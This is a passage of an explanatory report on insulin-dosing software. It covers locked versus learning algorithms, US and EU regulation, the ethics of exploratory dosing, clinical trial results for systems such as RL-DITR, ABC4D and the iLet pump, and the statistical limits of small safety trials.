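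A locked algorithm is one whose rule does not change in use. ESCADA counts as locked if its input is taken to be the patient's whole history, since the same history always gives the same dose, but it looks unlocked if the input is only today's meal and glucose. Makers and regulators should say what they count as the input. UpDoc's requirement of deterministic logic would not by itself exclude ESCADA, which is deterministic, but its requirement to leave core clinical decisions unchanged probably would.

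The FDA already accepts software that estimates a patient's needs during use. In its announcement on the iLet insulin pump, which sets basal, correction and mealtime doses, the FDA says that the algorithm "learns over time" to respond to the user's individual needs.

Testing becomes harder with each of these steps. Engineers can test a fixed calculator on every sensible combination of carbohydrate and glucose. They can't do this for a rule that depends on history, because even ten possible readings at each of 90 meals give 10⁹⁰ histories. Makers must then rely on simulation, theorems and a sample of patients. If the rule also changes, they must work out which earlier results still apply.

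### The European rules

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, software that informs treatment decisions is normally in class IIa. It moves to class IIb if those decisions could cause serious deterioration in a patient's health, and to class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. A large error in an insulin dose can kill, so the maker of insulin-dosing software would have to justify any class below III. A closed-loop system that measures glucose and uses it to control insulin delivery is in class III. An independent organization, or notified body, must assess devices in all three classes before they are sold.

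The EU's AI Act, in force since August 1, 2024, treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if a notified body must assess the device. The act also requires makers of high-risk systems to manage risks, keep automatic logs and let people oversee and stop the system. It probably covers a Gaussian process that learns from readings but not a simple titration table, because it excludes software that only follows rules written by people.

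The act also has a counterpart to the US change plan. If a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the maker specified and documented at the first assessment do not count as a substantial modification, so they do not require a new assessment under the act.

As adopted, the EU AI Act applies its high-risk duties to medical devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying this to August 2, 2028 at the latest. In December, it proposed revising the device rules so that most of these duties would not apply directly to medical devices. Makers therefore have to plan around the device regulation first and confirm the AI Act's timetable before launch.

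### When exploration becomes an experiment

Clearance allows a maker to sell software for treatment, but it does not settle whether the software may test doses on patients. The Belmont Report, the 1979 statement of principles behind US research ethics, distinguishes medical practice, which aims to benefit the individual patient, from research, which aims to produce general knowledge. A new or unusual treatment is not automatically research, but the report says radically new procedures should be studied in formal research early on.

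Ordinary titration is practice by this definition, even though every dose provides information. Exploration is harder to classify, because it can serve different people.

| What the software does | Who benefits from the information | How to treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the dose it expects to come closest to the target | The patient | Ordinary care |
| Gives 2 units instead of 1.35 to learn the patient's correction factor | The same patient, at later meals | Care, if the patient has agreed to it |
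| Gives a dose near the limit only to find where the safe range ends | Nobody, if the patient will never need that dose | Research, if anyone can justify it at all |
| Assigns different doses at random to improve the software | Mainly future patients | Research |

Research on people normally requires informed consent and approval by an independent ethics committee. A safety study of an uncleared dosing device is also research, even if the algorithm never explores deliberately.

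A consent form for exploration should say how far a test dose may be from the best-known dose and how often this will happen. The software can enforce that promise with a limit on each dose:

expected distance from target − smallest expected distance available ≤ e

In the earlier example, the 2-unit dose had an average distance of 20 mg/dl from the target, compared with 13.5 mg/dl for the 1.35-unit dose. A patient who has accepted an e of 5 would not get the larger dose, because its average distance is 6.5 mg/dl greater. A patient who refuses exploration has an e of zero and should still get treatment. Consent should not loosen the safety limit, which applies to everyone.

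Independent monitoring matters because patients cannot detect a small increase in risk and the software's maker has an interest in continuing the trial. Suppose a trial has 100 patients who each eat three meals a day, and the protocol permits glucose below 54 mg/dL after 0.1 percent of meals. If the true rate equals that limit, the monitoring committee should expect 10 episodes in the first 10,000 meals, or about 33 days. Under a rule to stop the trial if 18 episodes occur in that period, the chance of stopping is about 1.4 percent if the true rate equals the limit and about 70 percent if it is twice the limit. These figures assume that episodes are independent, but a few patients may account for most of them, so the committee also needs to see each patient's results.

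### Should the rule be locked?

With a locked rule, patients use the same software that the maker tested, so the evidence from those tests stays relevant, and an investigator can reproduce any dose. Locking also prevents bad data from some users from changing the doses recommended to others. If many users treat low glucose with juice and don't record it, software that retrains itself could learn that large doses are harmless and recommend them to everyone.

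The main argument against locking is that known faults remain until someone releases an update, and that the patients who use the software may come to differ from those in the original study. The FDA (2024) describes improvement from real-world data as one of the greatest potential benefits of machine learning. A fully fixed calculator is not a safe default either, because a wrong carbohydrate ratio causes the same error at every meal.

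Separating the patient's estimates from the rule resolves much of this disagreement. Software can learn a patient's carbohydrate ratio under a locked rule. Whether the rule should also change automatically remains a question, but the difficulty of detecting harm is a reason to lock it. Suppose a new version of the rule doubles the share of meals followed by glucose below 54, from 0.1 to 0.2 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this at the usual 5 percent significance level, a maker would need about 23,500 meals on each version. One patient would take more than 21 years to eat that many, but 1,000 patients would take about eight days. A rule that changes separately for each patient can therefore become more dangerous without anyone being able to tell.

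Updates also affect the mathematical guarantee. ESCADA's failure probability, δ, covers one patient's whole treatment with one algorithm. If a maker releases ten versions over that time and allows each a 5 percent chance of failure, the combined chance could be as high as 50 percent. To keep the total at 5 percent, the maker would have to allow each version only 0.5 percent, which would require wider safety margins.

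The best arrangement for insulin is to let the software update its estimates for each patient within limits a clinician sets, but to lock the rule that turns those estimates into doses. The maker can then improve the rule in numbered versions under a change plan. Each new version should go first to a small group of consenting users, and the maker should be able to restore the previous version if low glucose readings increase.

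## What has been shown in patients?

Researchers have tested many kinds of insulin-dosing software in patients, and glucose control was usually about as good as with ordinary care, or better. Most of the software followed a rule its developers had set in advance, and a clinician often checked the doses. Fewer trials tested software that updated its estimates of the patient during treatment, and their results are mixed.

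Most trials report one of two measures. *Time in range* is the share of time a patient's glucose is between 70 and 180 mg/dl. *HbA1c* is a blood test that reflects average glucose over the previous two to three months, and many patients aim for a value below 7 percent.

### Weekly doses from a glucose sensor

In February 2026, El Fathi, Nass and colleagues published a randomized trial of software that adjusts doses of degludec, a long-acting insulin, in type 2 diabetes. According to the University of Virginia's *New CDT Algorithm Can Better Manage Type 2 Diabetes, Study Finds* (2026), 30 people took part for 16 weeks. In one group, an algorithm recommended a new dose every week using the last two weeks of data from a continuous glucose sensor. The other group adjusted their insulin using fingerstick readings. Veeva's *The effect and safety of a novel CGM based titration algorithm* reports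 that participants were randomized two to one, so about 20 people used the algorithm and about 10 used fingerstick readings.

Time in range rose by 21 percentage points with the algorithm (from 54.1 to 75.3 percent) and by 5 points with fingersticks (from 50.2 to 55.3 percent). The university's announcement includes no figures for low glucose. According to the announcement, longer trials with more participants must confirm the result. Novo Nordisk, which makes degludec, funded the trial.

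Syfrah, which republishes trial registrations, lists three parts of the algorithm: a glucose level that guides the titration, a personalized target, and a safety feature for hypoglycemia. The algorithm therefore adapted to each patient's data, but it looks like a fixed rule with better inputs, because the registration does not mention an estimated dose-response curve or any exploration. The clinical team reviewed the doses.

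Some of the benefit may have come from seeing the sensor readings. The comparison group wore sensors but could not see the readings, and people who can see their glucose may change what they eat. A larger trial, FreeDM2, tested the effect of a sensor without a dosing algorithm. HealthDay's *Continuous glucose monitoring improves blood glucose control in type 2 diabetes* reports that 198 adults used a sensor and 105 used fingersticks, while both groups adjusted their own basal insulin for 16 weeks. Time in range rose from 40 to 54 percent with the sensor and from 42 to 45 percent without it, according to Close Concerns. Two episodes of severe hypoglycemia occurred, both in the fingerstick group.

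The sensor users in FreeDM2 therefore gained 11 points more than the others, compared with 16 points in the Virginia trial. If the sensor helped equally in both trials, the algorithm accounts for only about 5 of the 16 points. With ten people in the comparison group, those 5 points could easily be chance.

An ordinary titration rule can also do well with sensor data. In the ONWARDS 9 trial, 51 adults with type 2 diabetes started icodec, a once-weekly insulin. Healio (2025) reports that the dose was adjusted each week according to sensor readings before breakfast. Over 26 weeks, average HbA1c fell from 8.18 to 7 percent and time in range rose from 54.4 to 76.4 percent, almost the same improvement as with the Virginia algorithm. But these patients were new to insulin and the trial had no comparison group, so some of the gain came from starting treatment. HbA1c fell below 7 percent in 46 percent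 of participants, and 42 percent reached that level without clinically significant or severe hypoglycemia in the last 12 weeks.

To measure what an algorithm adds, a trial should let both groups see their sensor readings and change doses equally often, so that only the dosing rule differs.

### An AI system against senior physicians

*Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared software with doctors in 149 patients with type 2 diabetes at three hospitals in Shanghai. For five days, 75 patients received insulin doses that the software recommended and a physician confirmed. Senior endocrinologists with more than ten years of experience chose the doses for the other 74.

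| | Software | Senior physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Time in range | 76.4% | 73.6% |
| Time between 54 and 70 mg/dl | 3.3% | 3.1% |
| Time above 250 mg/dl | 4.0% | 4.2% |
| Average glucose (mg/dl) | 140 | 144 |
| Patients with severe hypoglycemia | 0 | 0 |

This was a noninferiority trial, which tests whether a treatment is at most slightly worse than the standard one. The researchers decided in advance to accept a time in range up to 6 percentage points lower, or almost an hour and a half a day. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference ran from 2.7 points worse to 8.0 points better, so the software met this criterion, but the trial did not show that it was better than the doctors.

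The developers had built the model before the trial. Each day it used the patient's latest glucose values and insulin doses to calculate doses for the next 24 hours. Ying and colleagues do not describe any retraining during the trial, so its rule for calculating doses seems to have stayed the same even as the patient's data changed.

Doctors accepted 752 of the software's 760 recommendations and rejected the other eight, which might have been the most dangerous ones. The trial therefore tested the software together with doctors who could reject its advice. The software made about two recommendations per patient per day. At the same rates, about once every seven weeks a patient using it at home would receive a recommendation that a doctor would have rejected.

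Hospital conditions also made the task easier. Staff measured glucose before meals and at bedtime, patients got standard meals, and other diabetes drugs stayed the same. The trial excluded people with severe heart, liver or kidney disease.

### Trials that have not reported results

Syfrah lists a follow-up at Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai, NCT06319300, which compares AI with physicians in general wards. Many patients in these wards have a main illness other than diabetes, so their insulin needs may change faster. The researchers planned to enroll 140 people and finish in May 2026. The trial's record, last updated in August 2025, still lists it as recruiting and has no results.

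NCT07291804, a trial in Guangzhou, used software that is closer to the learning algorithms in earlier sections. The software continuously estimates each patient's insulin sensitivity from glucose readings and insulin doses. According to Syfrah, the trial was planned for 140 people starting basal insulin and ended in December 2025. According to the record from that month, the researchers were still verifying the data.

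The Guangzhou trial may not be able to show whether learning helps, because the groups also differ in how often their doses change. The software adjusts doses every three days at first and weekly after two weeks, while doctors adjust the comparison group's doses at visits in weeks 4, 8, 12 and 24. A simple rule that adjusted doses as often as the software might work just as well.

Two other trials involve mealtime insulin. ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence (AI)-powered mealtime insulin dose-assisted decision-making system* (2023) describes a randomized trial that compared the system with physicians in Beijing and ended in July 2022. Its record, last edited in August 2023, lists no results. Tundra Space's *Safety and Feasibility of a Machine-Learning Bolus Priming* describes a 16-person trial of a mealtime dosing module trained by reinforcement learning and added to an insulin pump's algorithm.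 It was due to end in July 2025. If successful trials are more likely to be published, the published record will look too favorable, though missing results don't mean that a system failed.

### RL-DITR: reinforcement learning from hospital records

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, tested a system called RL-DITR, also at Zhongshan Hospital. They developed it using records of 119,941 days of treatment from 12,981 hospital patients. Its *patient model* predicts how glucose will respond to insulin, and its *policy* chooses the dose.

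The researchers divided each day into seven periods, such as before breakfast and after lunch. The patient model compresses a patient's history into a list of numbers, the state s. Given a dose a, it predicts the next state and the reward:

(next state, reward) = f(s, a)

It also predicts glucose from each state. Its average error was 38 mg/dl on patients left out of training and 41 mg/dl at another hospital. These errors matter because the safe range is only 110 mg/dl wide.

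The reward uses the constants of the risk function r(G) from the earlier section on leveling:

reward = 1 − min(r(G), 15.5) ÷ 7.75, or −1 if glucose is below 70

A reading of 112.5 mg/dl earns a reward of 1, a reading of 150 earns about 0.6, and a reading of 180 earns about 0. Readings of 65, 40 and 230 all earn −1, a weakness shared by one of the rewards described earlier. Each period counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, so a reading taken a day from now counts about half as much as one taken now.

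Wang and colleagues then trained the policy on three goals at once:

- choose doses that led to high rewards in the hospital records
- choose doses that lead to high rewards when the patient model simulates the outcome
- stay close to the doses that doctors actually gave

Training on simulated outcomes poses no risk to patients, but the policy could learn to exploit errors in the patient model. Imitating doctors limits this, because a dose that looks excellent only because the simulation is wrong will usually be far from what a doctor would give. Unlike ESCADA, the system doesn't use confidence intervals to certify that doses are safe.

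RL-DITR recommends doses by simulating the next seven periods, keeping the ten most promising dose sequences at each step, and choosing the one with the highest total reward. All its trial and error took place before treatment. New readings from a patient changed its recommendations but not the policy.

The researchers tested RL-DITR in 16 patients with type 2 diabetes for up to five days. Average daily glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol per liter (about 200 to 155 mg/dl). Time in range rose from 61.4 percent in the first 24 hours to 85.5 percent in the last 24, while time below 70 mg/dl stayed at just over 1 percent. Nobody had severe hypoglycemia. Doctors reviewed every recommendation and adopted 90.2 percent of them.

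The trial had no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from RL-DITR. Patients in a diabetes ward would normally improve with regular meals and doctors adjusting their insulin. When Wang and colleagues calculated how many patients they needed, they assumed that clinicians' usual adjustments would lower average glucose by 2.5 mmol per liter, the same amount it fell with the software.

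### Why agreement with doctors is a weak measure of safety

Much of the other evidence for RL-DITR compares its doses with doctors' doses. A panel of three specialists recommended 226 doses for 40 patients, and the researchers measured how much other recommendations differed from the panel's.

| Who recommended the dose | Average difference from the panel (units) |
|---|---|
| Junior physicians | 1.46 |
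| Intermediate physicians | 1.27 |
| RL-DITR | 1.18 |
| Senior physicians | 0.95 |

An average like this can hide a single disastrous dose. Suppose one program recommends 1 unit too little every time, so its average error is 1 unit. A second program matches the panel on 225 doses but once recommends 40 units instead of 4. The second program's average error is 36 ÷ 226, or 0.16 units, which is about six times smaller, even though the 40-unit dose could kill someone.

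The same difference in dose can also be harmless for one patient and dangerous for another. Wang and colleagues considered a dose to be in "clinical agreement" with the panel if it changed the insulin in the same direction and differed by no more than 20 percent. For our patient with type 1 diabetes, a dose 20 percent above the correct 7 units is 8.4 units, which would bring glucose down to 54 mg/dl instead of 110. Many people with type 2 diabetes are less sensitive to insulin. If each unit lowered glucose by only 10 mg/dl, the extra 1.4 units would lower it by 14 mg/dl.

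The doctors' dose may be wrong. If doctors are slow to raise insulin because they fear hypoglycemia, software that matches their doses perfectly will also leave patients with high glucose. RL-DITR's doses also agree with doctors' doses partly because it was trained to stay close to them.

Adoption rates have a similar weakness, since they partly measure how much doctors trust the software. In another test of RL-DITR, endocrinologists reviewed 40 of its treatment plans and repeated the review at least two weeks later, after working with the system. Adoption rose from about 59 to 77.5 percent, which Wang and colleagues interpret as growing trust. That trust may have been justified, but adoption would also rise if doctors became less critical.

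Cases where the doctor and the algorithm disagree are more informative. The mealtime insulin trial in Beijing planned to measure glucose for four hours after each injection where their doses differed. But these measurements show only how well the doctor's dose worked, because the patient never took the algorithm's. Researchers could learn more by choosing randomly between the two doses whenever an independent safety check accepts both and the patient has consented.

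### A fixed rule that patients could follow at home

*Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed seven randomized trials published from 2020 to 2025. One of the clearest improvements came from software that did not learn.

In that eight-week trial, Nayak and colleagues at Stanford tested a voice assistant for basal insulin in 32 adults with type 2 diabetes. Patients in one group told an Amazon Alexa device their fasting glucose, and it gave them a new dose from a rule that a clinician had approved. The other group received standard care.

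| | Voice assistant | Standard care |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to the best dose | 15 days | More than 56 days |
| Average number of dose changes | 7.3 | 1.6 |
| Reached their glucose goal | 81.3% | 25.0% |
| Change in fasting glucose (mg/dl) | −45.9 | +23.0 |

Nobody had severe hypoglycemia, and the number of milder episodes was similar in both groups. When one occurred, the protocol lowered the dose automatically. The main advantage was probably that patients changed their dose more than four times as often. Patients reported their own glucose levels and insulin use, though, so inaccurate reports could explain some of the difference.

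New algorithms should therefore have to beat a simple dosing rule that patients follow promptly, because standard care with only one or two dose changes in eight weeks is much easier to beat.

### Software that learned during treatment

Two of the trials in the review tested mealtime calculators that learn from each patient with type 1 diabetes. Both calculators, ABC4D and PEPPER, use *case-based reasoning*. They store earlier meals with their doses and results, find the one most similar to the current meal, and adjust the dose based on its result. Both trials used a crossover design, so each participant used the learning calculator for 12 weeks and an ordinary one for another 12.

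ABC4D did not improve glucose control. Among the 33 participants in the analysis, the median change in daytime time in range was 0.1 percentage points with ABC4D and 1.9 with the ordinary calculator, a difference that chance could explain. In the PEPPER trial, time in range was 62.5 percent with PEPPER and 58.4 percent in the control group, which chance could also explain. That trial ended early because a device was discontinued, and many participants dropped out. Neither trial found an increase in harm.

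One possible reason is that patients did not always take the recommended doses. They accepted 78.7 percent of ABC4D's mealtime recommendations, compared with 93.5 percent of the ordinary calculator's, and they also reduced ABC4D's doses more. In PEPPER, safety limits restricted about 5 percent of the recommendations for a typical participant. At four doses a day, that is one every five days, so the limits were in regular use.

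A more successful trial tested software that adjusts both basal and mealtime insulin once a week. The trial, described in *A Bayesian decision support system for automated insulin doses in adults*, included 84 adults with type 1 diabetes who injected insulin and had an HbA1c of at least 7.5 percent. Both groups wore glucose sensors for 12 weeks, and the comparison group used a calculator that did not adapt. HbA1c fell from 8.6 to 8.1 percent with the software and from 8.6 to 8.5 percent without it. Neither group had any reported cases of severe hypoglycemia or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous buildup of acid in the blood.

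After adjustment, the benefit was 0.40 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from 0.05 to 0.75, so the true benefit could be substantial or almost nothing. Sensors might explain the difference in the Virginia trial, but they can't here because both groups had them. But the software also adjusted basal insulin, so the trial does not show that learning improves mealtime doses on its own.

Aradóttir, Bengtsson and colleagues, in *Feasibility of a New Approach to Initiate Insulin in Type 2 Diabetes*, studied whether two weeks of data could predict how much degludec a patient would eventually need. They followed eight people who were new to insulin for up to 84 days. The final doses ranged from 20 to 123 units, with a median of 37. The predictions were never too high, but they were typically about 27 percent too low, and in one case 76 percent.

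A low estimate can still save time. Under the American Diabetes Association's example rule, going from 10 units to 37 takes about 42 days. If the software could safely move a patient to 27 units after two weeks, the patient would need about 15 more days to reach 37. Nobody in this study had severe hypoglycemia, but eight people are too few to show that the method rarely overestimates.

The iLet insulin pump learns more of the treatment for itself. It starts with only the patient's body weight and adapts its doses as it collects glucose readings. Its main trial, published in 2022, compared it with usual care in 326 people with type 1 diabetes for 13 weeks. HbA1c fell from 7.9 to 7.3 percent with the iLet and stayed at 7.7 percent with usual care. There were 17.7 episodes of severe hypoglycemia per 100 patient-years with the iLet and 10.8 with usual care. The trial was too small to show whether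 this difference was a real increase or due to chance.

This is good evidence that a device can adapt to patients and improve their average glucose. It applies less directly to injections, which can't be reversed.

Software in a pump can also use AI without learning from the patient. Kovatchev and colleagues trained a neural network on about 4.5 million simulated days to copy an existing pump algorithm. Rodrigues and colleagues report that in 20-hour sessions at a hotel, time in range was 86 percent with the network and 87 percent with the original. The network ran about six times faster but was designed to give the same doses.

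### Warfarin and other treatments

A larger trial, COAG, published in 2013, tested formulas fixed beforehand for dosing warfarin. It compared two formulas for the first days of treatment in 1,015 patients. One used clinical facts such as age and body size, and the other also used variants of the genes CYP2C9 and VKORC1. Over the first four weeks, both groups spent about 45 percent of the time in the target INR range. A more detailed formula for the first doses may add little once doctors can adjust the dose to a patient's INR readings.

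Algorithms with a certified safe set have been tested in people much less often. StageOpt was tested in one patient, who received electrical stimulation instead of a drug, and ESCADA was tested only in simulations.

### What no severe episodes in a small trial can prove

Suppose each patient has a probability p of severe hypoglycemia during a trial. The chance that none of n patients has an episode is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with a perfect record, at 95 percent confidence, is the p for which this chance is 5 percent:

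p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For the 16 patients in the RL-DITR trial, that is 17 percent. If a system caused severe hypoglycemia in one patient in six, about 5 percent of trials this size would still have no episodes.

The length of the trial matters too. Sixteen patients treated for five days provide only 80 patient-days of evidence. If the risk is the same every day, the upper limit is 3 ÷ 80 episodes per patient per day, or about 14 a year.

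| Software | Patients using it | Days each | Upper limit on patients harmed during the trial | Upper limit on episodes per patient per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-DITR | 16 | 5 | 17% | 14 |
| Voice assistant | 16 | 56 | 17% | 1.2 |
| AI system in three Shanghai hospitals | 75 | 5 | 3.9% | 2.9 |
| Bayesian system for type 1 diabetes | 42 | 84 | 6.9% | 0.3 |

These figures assume that everyone completed the trial. They are upper limits, and the true rates are probably much lower. But a five-day hospital trial can't show whether the software is safe for years of use at home.

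To rule out a 1 percent rate of severe episodes, a trial needs 299 patients with none, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5 percent. If one patient has an episode, it needs 473. Ruling out a rate of 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 patients with no episodes.

Showing that software is no more dangerous than usual care is harder still, because patients on usual care have severe episodes too. Suppose the usual rate is 10 episodes per 100 patient-years and new software doubles it. A 13-week trial would need about 1,900 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase, even if episodes were independent. The iLet trial had about a sixth as many people.

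Combining trials helps when they test similar products. *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* cites an analysis of 65 randomized trials of automated insulin pumps, with 3,623 participants. Trials of dosing software for injections are harder to combine, because a weekly titration rule and an algorithm that learns mealtime doses can fail for different reasons.

The calculation also applies only to patients like those in the trial, under the same supervision. The general-ward trial in Shanghai excludes people with a history of severe or repeated hypoglycemia, who are among those most likely to have another episode. If doctors check every dose in a trial, even a perfect safety record doesn't show how safe the dosing would be without those checks.

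This matters for MODI because it works without a clinician's approval. Even if none of the 102 participants in its current trial has severe hypoglycemia in 13 weeks, the true rate over that period could still be as high as 2.9 percent. DreaMed and the FDA should keep counting severe episodes among the first several thousand users.
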